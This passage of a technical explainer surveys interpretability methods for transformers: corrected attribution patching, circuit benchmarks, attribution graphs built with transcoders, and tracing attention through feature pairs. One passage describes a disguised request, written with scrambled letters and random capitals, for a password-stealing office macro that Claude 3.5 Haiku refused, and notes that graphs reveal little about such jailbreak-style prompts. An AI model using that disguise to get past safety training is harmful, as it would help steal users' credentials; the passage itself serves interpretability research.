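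Zhang and Wang tested the score on 3,600 component-prompt pairs in Pythia-410M, counting an estimate as bad if its error exceeded 50 per cent. At a cut-off of 0.3, the score flagged 40 per cent of the pairs. It caught 89 per cent of the bad estimates (its recall), but only 36 per cent of the flagged estimates were bad (its precision). These figures imply that about 16 per cent of all estimates were bad but only about 3 per cent of the unflagged ones were, so the score is more reliable when it leaves an estimate unflagged than when it flags one.

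The reliability score can miss an error completely because it uses the curvature only at the clean value. In the earlier example, where the patch raises an attention score from 0 to 6, the gradient estimate is about three times the true effect. But the sigmoid has no curvature at 0, so the reliability score is 0, which wrongly indicates that the estimate is accurate.

Zhang and Wang suggest correcting only the flagged components. They report that on GPT-2 small's name task, with a cut-off of 0.1, this kept 97 per cent of the improvement for 28 per cent of the computation. But the score used to flag components requires computing δᵀHδ, which is the one-step correction. Flagging can therefore save computation only if the follow-up is more demanding, such as the five-step correction or a real patch.

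### Changing the rules of the backward pass

Relevance patching (RelP) keeps the formula of attribution patching but replaces the gradient. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, took the replacement from layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that distributes a network's output backwards over its parts, layer by layer, while aiming to keep the total the same. In practice the backward pass treats parts of the nonlinear steps as constants:

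- It holds attention weights at their clean values.
- It holds the scaling factor of each normalization step fixed.
- It writes an activation function such as GELU as x · Φ(x), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and holds Φ(x) fixed.
- Where a layer multiplies two quantities that depend on the same input, it halves the result so as not to count the input twice.

For a GELU neuron with an input of 1, the output is 0.841 and the slope is 1.083. If the patch sets the input to 0, the output falls by 0.841. The gradient predicts a fall of 1.083, while RelP predicts 0.841 because it approximates the neuron with a line through the origin. If the patch sets the input to another value, RelP is not exact.

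RelP needs two forward passes and one backward pass, the same as attribution patching. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared both methods with real patches on 100 pairs of name sentences in eight models. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the correlation with the real effects was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP. The gains were largest for MLP outputs and the residual stream, where the plain gradient was already known to do badly. A correlation depends heavily on the few largest values, so one badly misjudged layer could explain a figure as low as 0.006.

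Because RelP holds the attention weights fixed, it gives components such as the S-Inhibition heads no credit for changing where later heads attend.

Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM) still backpropagates through the attention weights but changes the gradient along that path. Edin, Christensen and colleagues introduced it in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* to restore the gradient that nearly vanishes when a head can get the same information from two positions. GIM makes three changes to the backward pass.

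One correction recomputes the softmax at a higher temperature by dividing the attention scores by a number above 1, which spreads the weights more evenly. Suppose three positions have scores of 6, 6 and 0, and attention to either of the first two is worth 1 logit while attention to the third is worth nothing. At the normal temperature, the slope of the output with respect to one of the high scores is about 0.0006. At a temperature of 2, chosen here for illustration, the third position gets more weight and the slope rises to about 0.006. The higher temperature is used only in the backward pass, so the model's answer stays the same.

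GIM also treats the normalization factor as a constant, as RelP does, and divides the gradient by 2 wherever the model multiplies two quantities that depend on the same input. Edin and colleagues illustrate the need for this division with the product of 4X and 5X. At X = 3 the product is 12 × 15 = 180, so setting X to 0 changes it by 180. The gradient at X = 3 is 120, which gives an estimate of 3 × 120 = 360, twice the real change.

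### Why GIM wins some tests and loses others

Zhang and Wang found GIM significantly worse than plain attribution patching on 12 of 13 combinations of model and task. On name sentences in GPT-2 small, GIM's error was 54.7 per cent, three times that of plain attribution patching. The exception was the task of continuing with a later year in GPT-2 small, where GIM's error was 41.4 per cent and plain attribution patching's was 44.1 per cent. However, Edin and colleagues report that GIM got the best results on a public benchmark for finding circuits.

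Much of the conflict is about what an attribution score should measure. Edin and colleagues compare two positions that carry the same information to two soldiers in a firing squad. Stopping either one doesn't save the prisoner, so testing one soldier at a time would suggest that neither was responsible. GIM is designed to estimate what happens when several attention scores change together, and it gives both positions credit. Zhang and Wang judge scores against the effect of patching one head, so they count that credit as error. They accept that GIM has a different purpose, finding sets of edges that reproduce the model's behaviour.

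The difference in purpose can't be the whole explanation, because GIM did better in another of their own tests. For the median head in Pythia-410M, GIM's error was 2.6 per cent, compared with 4.4 per cent for the plain gradient. The 12 comparisons in which GIM did worse concern the five heads with the largest effects. GIM may therefore improve the estimate for a typical head while distorting it for the heads that matter most.

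### Learning the error from a few real patches

Real patches show the effects of the components they test and also how wrong the gradient was about them. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, use these errors to correct the estimates of components that they didn't test. On a single prompt, the method works as follows:

1. Score all neurons in a layer with attribution patching.
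2. Sort them into eight groups by the size of their scores, and patch a small sample drawn equally from every group.
3. Take the median difference between real effect and estimate in the sample, and add it to the estimate of every untested neuron.
4. Spend the remaining patches on the neurons with the largest scores, and use their measured effects.

The median protects the correction from outliers. If the five errors in a sample are 0.02, 0.03, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.90, the median is 0.03 and the mean is 0.20. Correcting by the mean would make the estimates for most neurons worse. The sample also has to be representative. When Zhang and colleagues calculated the shift from the highest-scored neurons, which they had patched anyway, the overall error rose in eight of nine settings.

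With 256 patches per layer, the method lowered the average error on three tasks in Gemma-2-9B by 17 to 26 per cent, compared with a simpler procedure that used the same running time to patch more of the highest-scored neurons and made no correction. The reductions were 11 to 24 per cent in Qwen3-14B and 14 to 18 per cent in Qwen3-32B. To reduce the error to 1 per cent of the total effect on Gemma's name task, the simpler procedure needed 2,416 patches per layer and took 7.9 times as long as the correction. On subject-verb agreement, it needed only 32 patches and was faster than the correction.

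This method does little to reduce false negatives, because adding the same number to every untested estimate doesn't change their order. Both procedures already found nearly all of the ten largest effects.

Some of the gradient's errors recur across prompts, so they can be measured and corrected. Zhang and colleagues measured the gradient's error for individual attention heads on a set of calibration prompts, and used each head's average error to correct its average effect on new ones. On factual prompts, this reduced the error of the averages by 75 to 79 per cent in two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Curvature gave only small gains on factual recall, but that test measured the largest effects rather than average effects over many prompts. On name sentences in Qwen2.5-7B, Zhang and colleagues' correction increased the error by 52 per cent. Where it helps, they project that it takes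 500 to 2,700 prompts to save as much computation as the calibration uses, so it doesn't suit the study of a single prompt.

### Do better scores find better circuits?

Mueller and colleagues released the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) in 2025 to compare methods on the same models and tasks. It uses a method's scores to build circuits of increasing size. At each size it keeps the highest-scored edges, replaces the rest with contrast activations, and measures how much of the model's performance is left, with 1 meaning the same performance as the full model. Two numbers summarize the resulting curve:

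- CPR is the area under the curve, and higher is better. It ranks edges by signed score and so favours those that push towards the right answer.
- CMD is the area between the curve and 1, and lower is better. It ranks edges by the absolute size of their scores.

A circuit can get a CPR well above 1 by leaving out edges that push against the right answer, so that it performs better than the model it is supposed to explain. CMD therefore comes closer to testing whether the circuit behaves like the model. Zhang and Wang ran the benchmark on six combinations of model and task. Each table cell gives CPR first and CMD second.

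| Model and task | Plain gradient (EAP) | EAP-IG | Five curvature steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, names | 1.19 / 0.035 | 1.83 / 0.032 | 2.24 / 0.025 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, names | 0.27 / 0.041 | 1.64 / 0.019 | 1.76 / 0.018 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, multiple choice | 0.86 / 0.086 | 1.15 / 0.070 | 1.33 / 0.027 |
| Gemma-2-2B, names | 1.28 / 0.045 | 3.29 / 0.054 | 2.15 / 0.054 |
| Gemma-2-2B, multiple choice | 1.47 / 0.071 | 1.58 / 0.078 | 1.97 / 0.051 |
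| Gemma-2-2B, easy science questions | 1.43 / 0.037 | 1.60 / 0.043 | 1.94 / 0.017 |

On the name task in Qwen2.5-0.5B, the plain gradient had a CPR of 0.27, no better than the 0.28 that Edin and colleagues report for a random ranking of the edges. Both corrections raised it to more than 1.6. In Gemma-2-2B, however, the plain gradient had a lower CMD than EAP-IG on all three tasks, though a worse CPR. On the name task there, EAP-IG had a CPR of 3.29, and its circuits gave better answers than the plain gradient's but were less like the model.

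These results don't show which correction is best. Zhang and Wang left GIM out of this table, and Edin and colleagues compared GIM with EAP, EAP-IG and several other methods but not with the curvature correction. The curvature scores in the table also come from the version of the method that treats each edge separately, which needs more computation.

In *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework*, Gu, Nair and colleagues (2025) left the gradient scores uncorrected and used them only to remove the lowest-scoring edges, with a very low cut-off. They then ran edge pruning, which uses gradient descent to learn which of the remaining edges the circuit can do without. On the name task in GPT-2 small, keeping only the top 6 per cent of edges by score lost some of the S-Inhibition heads, while the combined method kept S-Inhibition heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10.

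The combination of gradient scores and edge pruning agreed with the hand-drawn circuit of Wang and colleagues at a rate of 0.759, compared with 0.698 for gradient scores alone and 0.772 for edge pruning on the full model. The combination took about 26 minutes, gradient scores alone took 4 seconds, and full edge pruning took about 49 minutes. Gu and colleagues tried only this model and task and didn't tune the cut-off.

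### How much do the circuits vary?

Even a well-corrected score can produce a different circuit when the method is run again. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Peyrard and Portet, 2025) treats a discovered circuit as a statistical estimate and studies its variance under EAP-IG. According to Zhang and Wang, the paper found that circuits are unstable when the prompts or the method's settings change.

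They measured the overlap between pairs of circuits for the same task with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of edges in both circuits by the number in at least one. The average was 0.89 for the name task in GPT-2 small. For Llama-3.2-1B it was 0.88 on names and 0.64 on the task of continuing with a later year. For two circuits of the same size, an index of 0.89 means about 6 per cent of the edges in each are missing from the other, and 0.64 means about 22 per cent. The version of Llama-3.2-1B trained to follow instructions averaged 0.74 on names and 0.85 on years, so stability on one model and task is a poor guide to stability on another.

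The circuits' performance varied much less than their edges. For the year task in Llama-3.2-1B, the standard deviation of the circuit error was 4 per cent of its mean. Circuits that differed in about a fifth of their edges therefore reproduced the model's behaviour almost equally well, and good performance couldn't show which set was right.

Some of the variation comes from the gradient itself. For the name task in GPT-2 small, Méloux and colleagues compared the plain gradient scores of individual edges with the exact effects of removing those edges, across prompts. The gradient scores were lower on average and, relative to their mean, varied more between prompts.

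## How does an attribution graph make its edges linear?

Corrected gradients are still estimates because the model is nonlinear between a component and the answer. Attribution graphs avoid this problem by changing the model so that the gradient from one feature to the next is exact.

Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic trained a cross-layer transcoder, replaced the MLP layers with it, and adjusted the resulting model to match the original exactly on one prompt. They then computed the edges with a modified backward pass. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda had built similar graphs in 2024 with transcoders that each cover a single layer.

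### Training a substitute for the MLP layers

A transcoder learns to predict the output of an MLP layer from its input. Each of its features has an encoder vector and a decoder vector. The dot product of the encoder vector with the residual stream gives the feature's pre-activation. The JumpReLU activation function keeps this value if it exceeds a learned threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. An active feature adds its decoder vector, multiplied by its activation, to the predicted output.

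In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature reads at one layer and has a separate decoder vector for that layer and every later one:

a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(W_enc(ℓ) · x(ℓ))

ŷ(ℓ) = Σ W_dec(ℓ′→ℓ) · a(ℓ′), summed over all layers ℓ′ ≤ ℓ

Here x(ℓ) is the residual stream at layer ℓ, a(ℓ) holds the feature activations, and ŷ(ℓ) is the prediction of the MLP output y(ℓ). Training minimizes the squared error ‖ŷ(ℓ) − y(ℓ)‖², summed over layers, plus a penalty for active features:

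λ Σ tanh(c · ‖W_dec,i‖ · a_i)

The constants λ and c set the strength and shape of the penalty. The tanh function levels off, so the penalty barely grows when a strongly active feature becomes stronger. The formula includes the length of the decoder vectors because training could otherwise lower the penalty by shrinking every activation and lengthening every decoder vector to compensate.

Ameisen and colleagues trained transcoders for an 18-layer research model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial Anthropic model. The largest one for the 18-layer model has 10 million features, about 88 of them active at each token, and a normalized reconstruction error of about 11.5 per cent. The largest one for Haiku has 30 million features, about 235 of them active at each token, and an error of 21.7 per cent. If these are squared errors, like the training loss, the error vector is roughly a third as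 long as the MLP output in the 18-layer model and nearly half as long in Haiku. Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) report in *CLT-Forge* that their open cross-layer transcoders for GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B explain about 70 to 80 per cent of the variance.

Features in a cross-layer transcoder can write to many layers, which makes the graphs simpler. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph built with single-layer transcoders contained a path of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The graph built with a cross-layer transcoder replaced them all with features in layer 1. The average path from input to output was 2.3 steps long with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with single-layer ones.

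### A model that is exact on one prompt

The replacement model is the original model with every MLP output replaced by the transcoder's prediction. The attention layers work as usual. For the 18-layer model, Ameisen and colleagues found that the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50 per cent of the test prompts. The test included only tokens that the original model predicted correctly but with less than 80 per cent confidence, so the rate on ordinary text is probably higher. Errors also build up from layer to layer. The transcoder was trained on the original model's activations, but in the replacement model its earlier errors alter its inputs.

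A substitute that gives a different answer half the time is a poor basis for explaining one particular answer. Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model for each prompt. They run the original model once, record its activations, and make three changes to the replacement model:

1. At each layer and position, they add back the error y − ŷ as a constant vector.
2. They hold the attention weights at their recorded values. The OV part of each head still copies information between positions.
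3. They hold the normalization denominators, the numbers by which the model divides to rescale the residual stream, at their recorded values.

On this prompt, every activation and every logit now matches the original model exactly, because the added errors guarantee it. Even a transcoder with no active features would match, since the error vectors would then contain the whole output of every MLP layer. The match is therefore no evidence that the transcoder is good. The errors are specific to this prompt, so the match would fail on another. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which is accurate only near one point.

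### Computing the edges

The only remaining nonlinearities in the local replacement model are the thresholds of its features. To make the edges linear, Ameisen and colleagues apply stop-gradients to the MLP outputs, the attention weights and the normalization denominators, so that the backward pass treats these values as constants. This leaves only additions to the residual stream, multiplications by OV matrices and divisions by fixed numbers, which are all linear.

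The edge from a source feature s to a target feature t is

A(s→t) = a(s) · w(s→t)

where a(s) is the source's activation and w(s→t) is the virtual weight, the change in the target's pre-activation per unit of the source's activation. The virtual weight adds up every route from the source's decoder vectors to the target's encoder vector that does not pass through another feature. A residual connection passes the vector on unchanged. An attention head multiplies it by the head's OV matrix and by the recorded attention weight.

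One of their examples is the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the 18-layer model completes with "DAG". Features on the word "Digital" feed into features at the end of the prompt that promote an acronym with a D in the right place. With invented numbers, suppose a "Digital" feature has an activation of 4 and two attention heads connect it to a target at the end:

- One head attends to "Digital" with weight 0.6, and its OV matrix turns the decoder vector into one whose dot product with the target's encoder vector is 1.0.
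- Another head attends to it with weight 0.2, and the dot product is −0.5.

If the source writes to only one layer and the normalization denominators are 1, the virtual weight is 0.6 × 1.0 + 0.2 × (−0.5) = 0.5, and the edge is 4 × 0.5 = 2.0.

In practice, researchers compute the edges into a target with one backward pass instead of listing the routes one by one. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), a study of Qwen models that uses single-layer transcoders, starts this pass by setting the gradient to the target's encoder vector at the point where the target reads the residual stream. The edge from each source is the dot product of the gradient at the source's output with the vector the source writes there. For a logit, the starting vector is the one the model uses to score that token, minus the average of these vectors over the vocabulary. Subtracting the average removes effects that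 shift every logit equally, since these don't change the probabilities.

One backward pass gives all the edges into one target, so a full graph needs a pass for every active feature. With about a hundred active features per position, a 20-token prompt needs about 2,000 passes.

Because everything between sources and target is linear, the incoming edges add up to the target's pre-activation:

h(t) = Σ a(s) · w(s→t)

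The sum runs over all nodes in earlier layers at the same or earlier positions. Token embeddings and error nodes contribute in the same way, except that their vectors have no separate activation to multiply by. Suppose the target in the acronym example has three inputs:

| Source | Activation | Virtual weight | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature on "Digital" | 4 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Feature at the end of the prompt | 3 | −0.4 | −1.2 |
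| Error node | none | none | 0.9 |
| Sum (pre-activation) | | | 1.7 |

Many transcoders also add a constant, called a bias, to each pre-activation. *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026), which applies the same construction to a model that generates images, combines the biases and similar constants into one number for each target. The edges into a target add up to its pre-activation minus that number.

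### Exact edges and real interventions

If the "Digital" feature dropped to zero while the other two sources kept their values, the pre-activation would fall by exactly 2.0, the value of the edge. An edge therefore measures the effect of the source's activation relative to zero, so computing it doesn't require a contrast prompt. Zero is the normal value for a feature, which is usually off, though it is an arbitrary value for an attention head.

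Without a contrast prompt, the graph also includes everything that similar prompts have in common. Ameisen and colleagues mention features for "this is a math problem" in graphs of addition prompts. Patching from another addition prompt would mostly leave those features out.

Attribution patching measures something different:

| | Attribution patching | Edge in an attribution graph |
|---|---|---|
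| Effect | Total effect on the output | Direct effect on one feature or logit |
| Model | Original | Local replacement model |
| Compared with | Contrast prompt | Source at zero |
| Arithmetic | Approximate | Exact |

Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) describe the transcoder edges in *circuit-tracer*, an open-source library for building these graphs, as exact. This description applies only to direct effects under the frozen conditions. A direct effect here can pass through attention heads but not through transcoder features. Wang and colleagues made the opposite choice in the name task, so the two kinds of direct effect are not comparable.

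An exact edge can still give a wrong prediction about the original model, because the transcoder may reach the same activations in a different way. Suppose an MLP in layer 1 adds 2 to some direction in the residual stream, and the MLP in layer 2 reads that 2 and adds another 2. A cross-layer transcoder can reproduce both outputs with a single layer-1 feature that writes 2 at both layers, with no reconstruction error.

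If we remove the first 2 from the residual stream between the layers, the total in the original model is 0, because layer 2 has nothing to read and adds nothing. In the transcoder version, the layer-1 feature has already fired and still writes its 2 at layer 2, so the total is 2.

The seven-step Copenhagen path is a likely case of this. Ameisen and colleagues observe that Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforce each other on that prompt, but the cross-layer graph does not show this. If the original model also works this way, the shorter graph is easier to read but wrong about the mechanism. They add that even a transcoder with no error on its training data might have learned a different function from the MLP layers and fail on unusual inputs. They therefore treat a graph as a source of hypotheses, which they test by intervening on the original model.

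### Thresholds

An edge describes a feature's pre-activation, but later features receive its activation, which is zero when the pre-activation is at or below the threshold. Mazur and colleagues write that the local replacement model is linear, apart from constants, only while the same features stay active.

Suppose the target in the acronym example has a threshold of 1.5. Its pre-activation is 1.7, so its activation is also 1.7. If the "Digital" feature falls from 4 to 3.5, its edge shrinks from 2.0 to 1.75 and the target's pre-activation falls to 1.45, which is below the threshold, so the target turns off. The linear prediction is a drop of 0.25, but the activation drops by 1.7, almost seven times as much. Everything that depended on the target also loses the target's contribution.

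The size of the jump depends on the activation function. JumpReLU jumps from zero to the threshold value when the pre-activation crosses it. The transcoders in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* use ReLU, which sets negative values to zero and has no jump. A small change that turns off a ReLU feature therefore has a small effect, and the linear prediction is wrong only for the part of the change that would take the feature below zero.

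The same problem arises for features that are just below their thresholds. If the target's pre-activation had been 1.45 on the original prompt, the target would have been off and absent from the standard graph. A slight increase in any of its positive inputs would switch it on, and its effects would then appear in the original model but not in the graph. Mazur and colleagues note that researchers can break down a pre-activation into its sources even for an inactive feature, so a researcher who suspects a particular feature is relevant can add it to the graph. Finding such a feature without already having one in mind is much harder, since nearly all of the 10 million features are off at any given token.

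### What frozen normalization hides

Holding the normalization denominator constant makes normalization linear without changing its result on the prompt, as *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) explains in a study of a model trained on the board game Othello. The frozen version does not capture how the denominator changes when a component changes.

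Suppose one component writes 3 into the first entry of a two-entry vector and another writes 4 into the second. The vector's length is 5, so dividing by the length gives 0.6 and 0.8, and a logit that adds these two entries is 1.4. If someone removes the component that wrote 3, the frozen calculation still divides by 5, and the logit falls by 0.6, to 0.8. In the real model the length shrinks to 4, so the remaining entry becomes 4/4 = 1 and the logit falls by only 0.4, to 1.

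Small features reduce curvature errors, but they don't remove this kind of error. Removing only 0.3 of the 3 lowers the logit by 0.06 in the frozen calculation and by about 0.012 in the real one, so the frozen value is about five times too large. The slope itself is wrong because it leaves out the effect of the change on the denominator.

*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) measured the error from freezing the final normalization's denominator in a real model. For each attention head, it compared the true direct effect on the logits, found by subtracting the head's output before the final normalization, with the estimate from a frozen denominator. The average difference was 49 per cent of the average size of the true effect (95 per cent confidence interval, 30 to 66 per cent). The paper did not test an attribution graph, but the graphs freeze the same denominator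 on the way to the logits.

Frozen normalization can also hide a mechanism completely. Ameisen and colleagues mention that the residual stream grows roughly exponentially from layer to layer in many models, including their 18-layer one. Other researchers have conjectured that this growth helps a model clear out old information. A layer can write something much larger than an earlier vector, so that normalization shrinks the earlier vector's share without the layer having to subtract it. In a graph with fixed denominators, no edge from that layer represents this suppression.

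Freezing normalization also avoids a problem with ordinary gradients. According to *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, removing one component makes normalization amplify all the others, which partly hides how much the removed component contributed. Ordinary gradients include this compensation, so they underestimate the component. The frozen value better measures how much a component added to the sum, but it is worse for predicting what would happen without that component.

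When Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in the local replacement model and in the original model, the effects often pointed in similar directions but differed greatly in size. They suspect that the missing normalization denominators are one reason, but they have not established this.

### Error nodes

An error node represents y − ŷ, the part of the MLP output at one layer and position that the transcoder failed to predict. Its outgoing edges are as exact as any others. The error enters the local replacement model as a recorded constant, with no formula connecting it to earlier features, so the node has no incoming edges and causes cannot be traced back past it.

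The graph also attributes some of the effects of earlier features to error nodes. Suppose a feature in layer 2 causes the MLP in layer 5 to add 1.0 to a target's input, and the transcoder's features account for 0.6 of this. The other 0.4 goes into the layer-5 error node. The graph then attributes an indirect effect of 0.6 to the layer-2 feature and 0.4 to the error node, even though the layer-2 feature caused all of it. If the transcoder misses the whole effect, the layer-2 feature has no path to the target through layer 5 and may look irrelevant.

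The error also stays at its recorded value when an intervention changes the activations. Suppose the real MLP output is 5 and the transcoder predicts 4, so the stored error is 1, and adding it makes the model exact on the original prompt. If an intervention lowers the real output to 3 and the prediction to 3.2, the local replacement model still adds 1 and gets 4.2, which is further from the real output than the prediction alone.

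In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a request to write an office macro that searches for passwords and steals them. The request was disguised with scrambled letters and random capitals. In the graph, features related to refusal were active at the start of the reply, but almost all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, so it was impossible to trace what in the request had set off the refusal.

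They were not surprised by this, because the prompt was very unlike typical text and a transcoder is likely to predict activations badly on such prompts. The 21.7 per cent error for Haiku is an average, so it is a poor guide to how much of a particular graph will consist of error nodes. Attempts to get past a model's safety training often use unusual text like this, and graphs may be least informative for those prompts.

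An error node marks where a cause is missing, but the graph has no marker for causes lost by freezing attention.

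## What is lost when attention patterns are frozen?

With the attention weights held constant, tracing a feature through a head takes only matrix multiplication. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (Ge, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) used this to calculate the effect of each node without a linear approximation. Freezing attention also lets researchers first explain what the model does given where its heads attend, and then explain why they attend there. The graphs of Ameisen and colleagues cover only the first part.

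If an intervention changes both a head's attention weights a(i,j) and the vectors x(j) that it copies, its output at position i changes by this sum over positions j:

Σ (a(i,j) · Δx(j) + Δa(i,j) · x(j) + Δa(i,j) · Δx(j)) · W_OV

A model with frozen attention patterns keeps only the change in what the head copies. It drops the change in where the head attends and the interaction between the two changes.

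Suppose a head at the end of a sentence gives "Mary" an attention weight of 0.8 and "John" a weight of 0.2. Copying from "Mary" adds 4 to the logit difference per unit of weight, and copying from "John" subtracts 4, so the head contributes 2.4. A feature at the end of the sentence produces this preference. Without it, both weights would be 0.5 and the head would contribute zero. The feature is therefore responsible for all 2.4 logits, but the frozen graph has no edge from it through this head, because the head copies nothing from the feature's position.

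An attention head generally computes its query from the vector at its own position, but it copies information from that position only to the extent that it attends there. Freezing attention patterns therefore removes nearly all query-side effects. It keeps key-side effects only where the information that attracts attention is also the information that the head copies.

Researchers still freeze attention in newer work. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* does so for Qwen models. Mazur and colleagues freeze it in an image generator where prompt words and parts of the image attend to each other. Their graphs can show that a word influenced part of an image, but not why that part attended to that word.

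### Three prompts with missing causes

Ameisen and colleagues describe prompts for which frozen attention makes their graphs essentially useless. One is "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Sally". Researchers had already explained this behaviour in small models through induction heads, which attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy it. Here the heads attend to "Sally" because it followed the earlier "Aunt", and "Aunt" is also the current token. The attribution graph has strong edges from "Sally" features to the answer, but it doesn't show why the heads attended to "Sally". Ameisen and colleagues concede that this is a kind of regression, since older methods could find the explanation.

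The other prompt is a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. Haiku answers B. In the graph, the answer comes from the letter B and from a feature active on tokens after "(b)". The graph would look much the same for any question with the answer B, so it doesn't show how the model picked out 1945.

Ameisen and colleagues looked further and found three features that seem to be active on the correct option of multiple-choice questions, and interventions showed that these features matter. They guessed that heads at the end of the prompt search for such a feature and copy the letter stored with it. They also mentioned an alternative in which the model tags "B" and "1945" with a shared marker and uses it to attend directly to the letter. The graph can't show which explanation is right because both depend on where heads attend.

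A graph can also mislead when most of it looks right. In the acronym example, "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to "DAG" are easy to follow, but "National" has very little influence on the answer in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that "National" mainly affects attention patterns, which the graph leaves out, but they didn't test this. Someone who read only the graph could conclude that the model hardly uses the word.

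### Interventions with the same blind spot

Testing a graph by intervention should reveal causes that the graph misses. In their main experiments, Ameisen and colleagues changed features in the original model but held the attention patterns at their values from the unchanged run, so these experiments couldn't reveal causes that act by changing attention patterns.

Suppose the "National" features affect the logit for "DAG" only through attention, and removing them would make several heads attend to the wrong words and lower that logit by 2. The graph predicts no change. An experiment with fixed attention also finds no change, because the attention patterns can't change, so it fails to detect the graph's error.

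Fixed attention is a sensible choice for testing the edges in the graph, since those edges are computed with attention held fixed. A successful test supports what the graph shows about which information the heads copy and how later features use it. Finding an effect that depends on changes in the attention weights requires letting the model recompute them after the intervention.

### Attention scores as sums over feature pairs

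Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, added the missing explanation. Before the softmax, a head's score for a query position and a key position is

score = x_qᵀ · W_QK · x_k

where x_q and x_k are the residual streams at the two positions, and W_QK is a fixed matrix that combines the head's query and key weights. The score is bilinear, meaning that it is linear in each vector if the other stays fixed. Kamath and colleagues use sparse autoencoders to write each vector as a sum of features plus a bias and an error. Multiplying out the sums gives one term for each pair of features:

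a_i · a_j · (v_iᵀ · W_QK · v_j)

where a_i and v_i are the activation and direction of a feature at the query position, and a_j and v_j those of a feature at the key position. Kamath and colleagues call this QK attribution. The table shows how the score for "Sally" might break down in the Aunt Sally prompt, with invented numbers.

| Query side | Key side | Calculation | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
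| "Name of aunt or uncle" | "Name of aunt or uncle" | 3 × 2 × 0.5 | 3.0 |
| "Name of aunt or uncle" | "Any name" | 3 × 4 × 0.05 | 0.6 |
| Bias | "Any name" | 4 × 0.25 | 1.0 |
| Terms with errors | | | −0.1 |
| Score | | | 4.5 |

The terms add up exactly to the score, but the attention weight on "Sally" also depends on the scores of all the other tokens, because the softmax normalizes across them. The "Name of aunt or uncle" feature on "Sally" has an attribution of 3.0 regardless of those other scores, and removing it lowers the score for "Sally" from 4.5 to 1.5. If the only other token has a score of 2, the weight on "Sally" falls from 0.92 to 0.38. If the other token has a score of −3, the weight falls only from 0.999 to 0.989.

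To explain why a head attended to one token, a researcher may have to find out what kept it from attending to the others. Kamath and colleagues compute the terms, including negative ones, for every position, but they have no automatic way to pick out the important inhibitory terms and look for them by hand.

The method also leaves out some effects of word order. Many models use rotary position embeddings, which make W_QK depend on the positions of the two tokens, so part of the attention score comes from information that no feature in the residual stream represents. For example, if a text mentions several aunts, an induction head should probably attend to the most recent one. Kamath and colleagues leave these effects for later work.

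The number of terms grows with the square of the number of active features. If 100 features are active at each position, a single head has 10,000 feature pairs for each pair of positions. A 20-token prompt has 210 pairs of positions, counting each position with itself, so the head has 2.1 million terms, and a model with 144 heads has about 300 million. Adding up all the terms that involve each feature shortens the list for each pair of positions from 10,000 terms to 200 totals. But a key feature that contributes +3 with one query feature and −3 with another gets a total of zero and looks irrelevant.

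### Finding the heads behind an edge

A researcher also needs to know which heads to examine. An edge between two transcoder features sums every route through the attention layers between them, and the number of routes grows exponentially with the number of layers. With 12 heads per layer, a vector can pass through any one head or skip the layer, so five layers give 13⁵ routes, more than 370,000, even without counting the different positions a route can pass through.

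Kamath and colleagues avoid this by placing features at every layer, so that an edge never passes through more than one head in a row. They train a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream at each layer and connect only features in adjacent layers. An edge then has three parts: one through the attention heads, one through the MLP layer and one through the residual connection. The contribution of head h, which they call its head loading, is

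a_s · a_t · (v_tᵀ · O_h · V_h · v_s) · attention_h(p_s, p_t)

Here s is the source feature, t is the target feature, a and v are a feature's activation and direction, O_h and V_h are the output and value matrices of head h, and the last factor is the observed attention weight between the two features' positions. A researcher can select an edge between two words, see which heads have the largest loadings, and then identify the feature pairs that raised or lowered those heads' attention scores.

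This solution gives up an advantage of transcoders, which make the path through each MLP layer linear. Sparse autoencoders on the residual stream leave the MLP layers as they are, so Kamath and colleagues use gradients to estimate each layer's contribution to each edge. They acknowledge that these attributions may be hard to interpret or may hold only for a single prompt. They also tried two methods that keep transcoders for the MLP layers or extend them to attention, but in both, errors built up in the residual stream across layers until error nodes dominated the attributions.

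The formula for head loadings still uses the observed attention weight, so a feature that acts only by attracting or directing attention gets no edge from this part of the calculation. The feature appears instead in the list of feature pairs attached to an edge, and a researcher will find it only by opening an edge that runs through the head.

### What the attention scores revealed

On the Aunt Sally prompt, a small set of heads carried the edges from "Sally" to the answer. Their attention scores came from a tendency to attend to any name and a tendency to attend to names of aunts and uncles. To test this, Kamath and colleagues selected the heads with high loadings, between 3 and 10 per cent of the model's heads, and reduced the "name of aunt or uncle" features on "Sally" only where these heads compute their attention scores. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names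 for aunts. The features kept their other roles in the model, so the experiment isolated their effect on attention scores, which a graph with frozen attention patterns omits.

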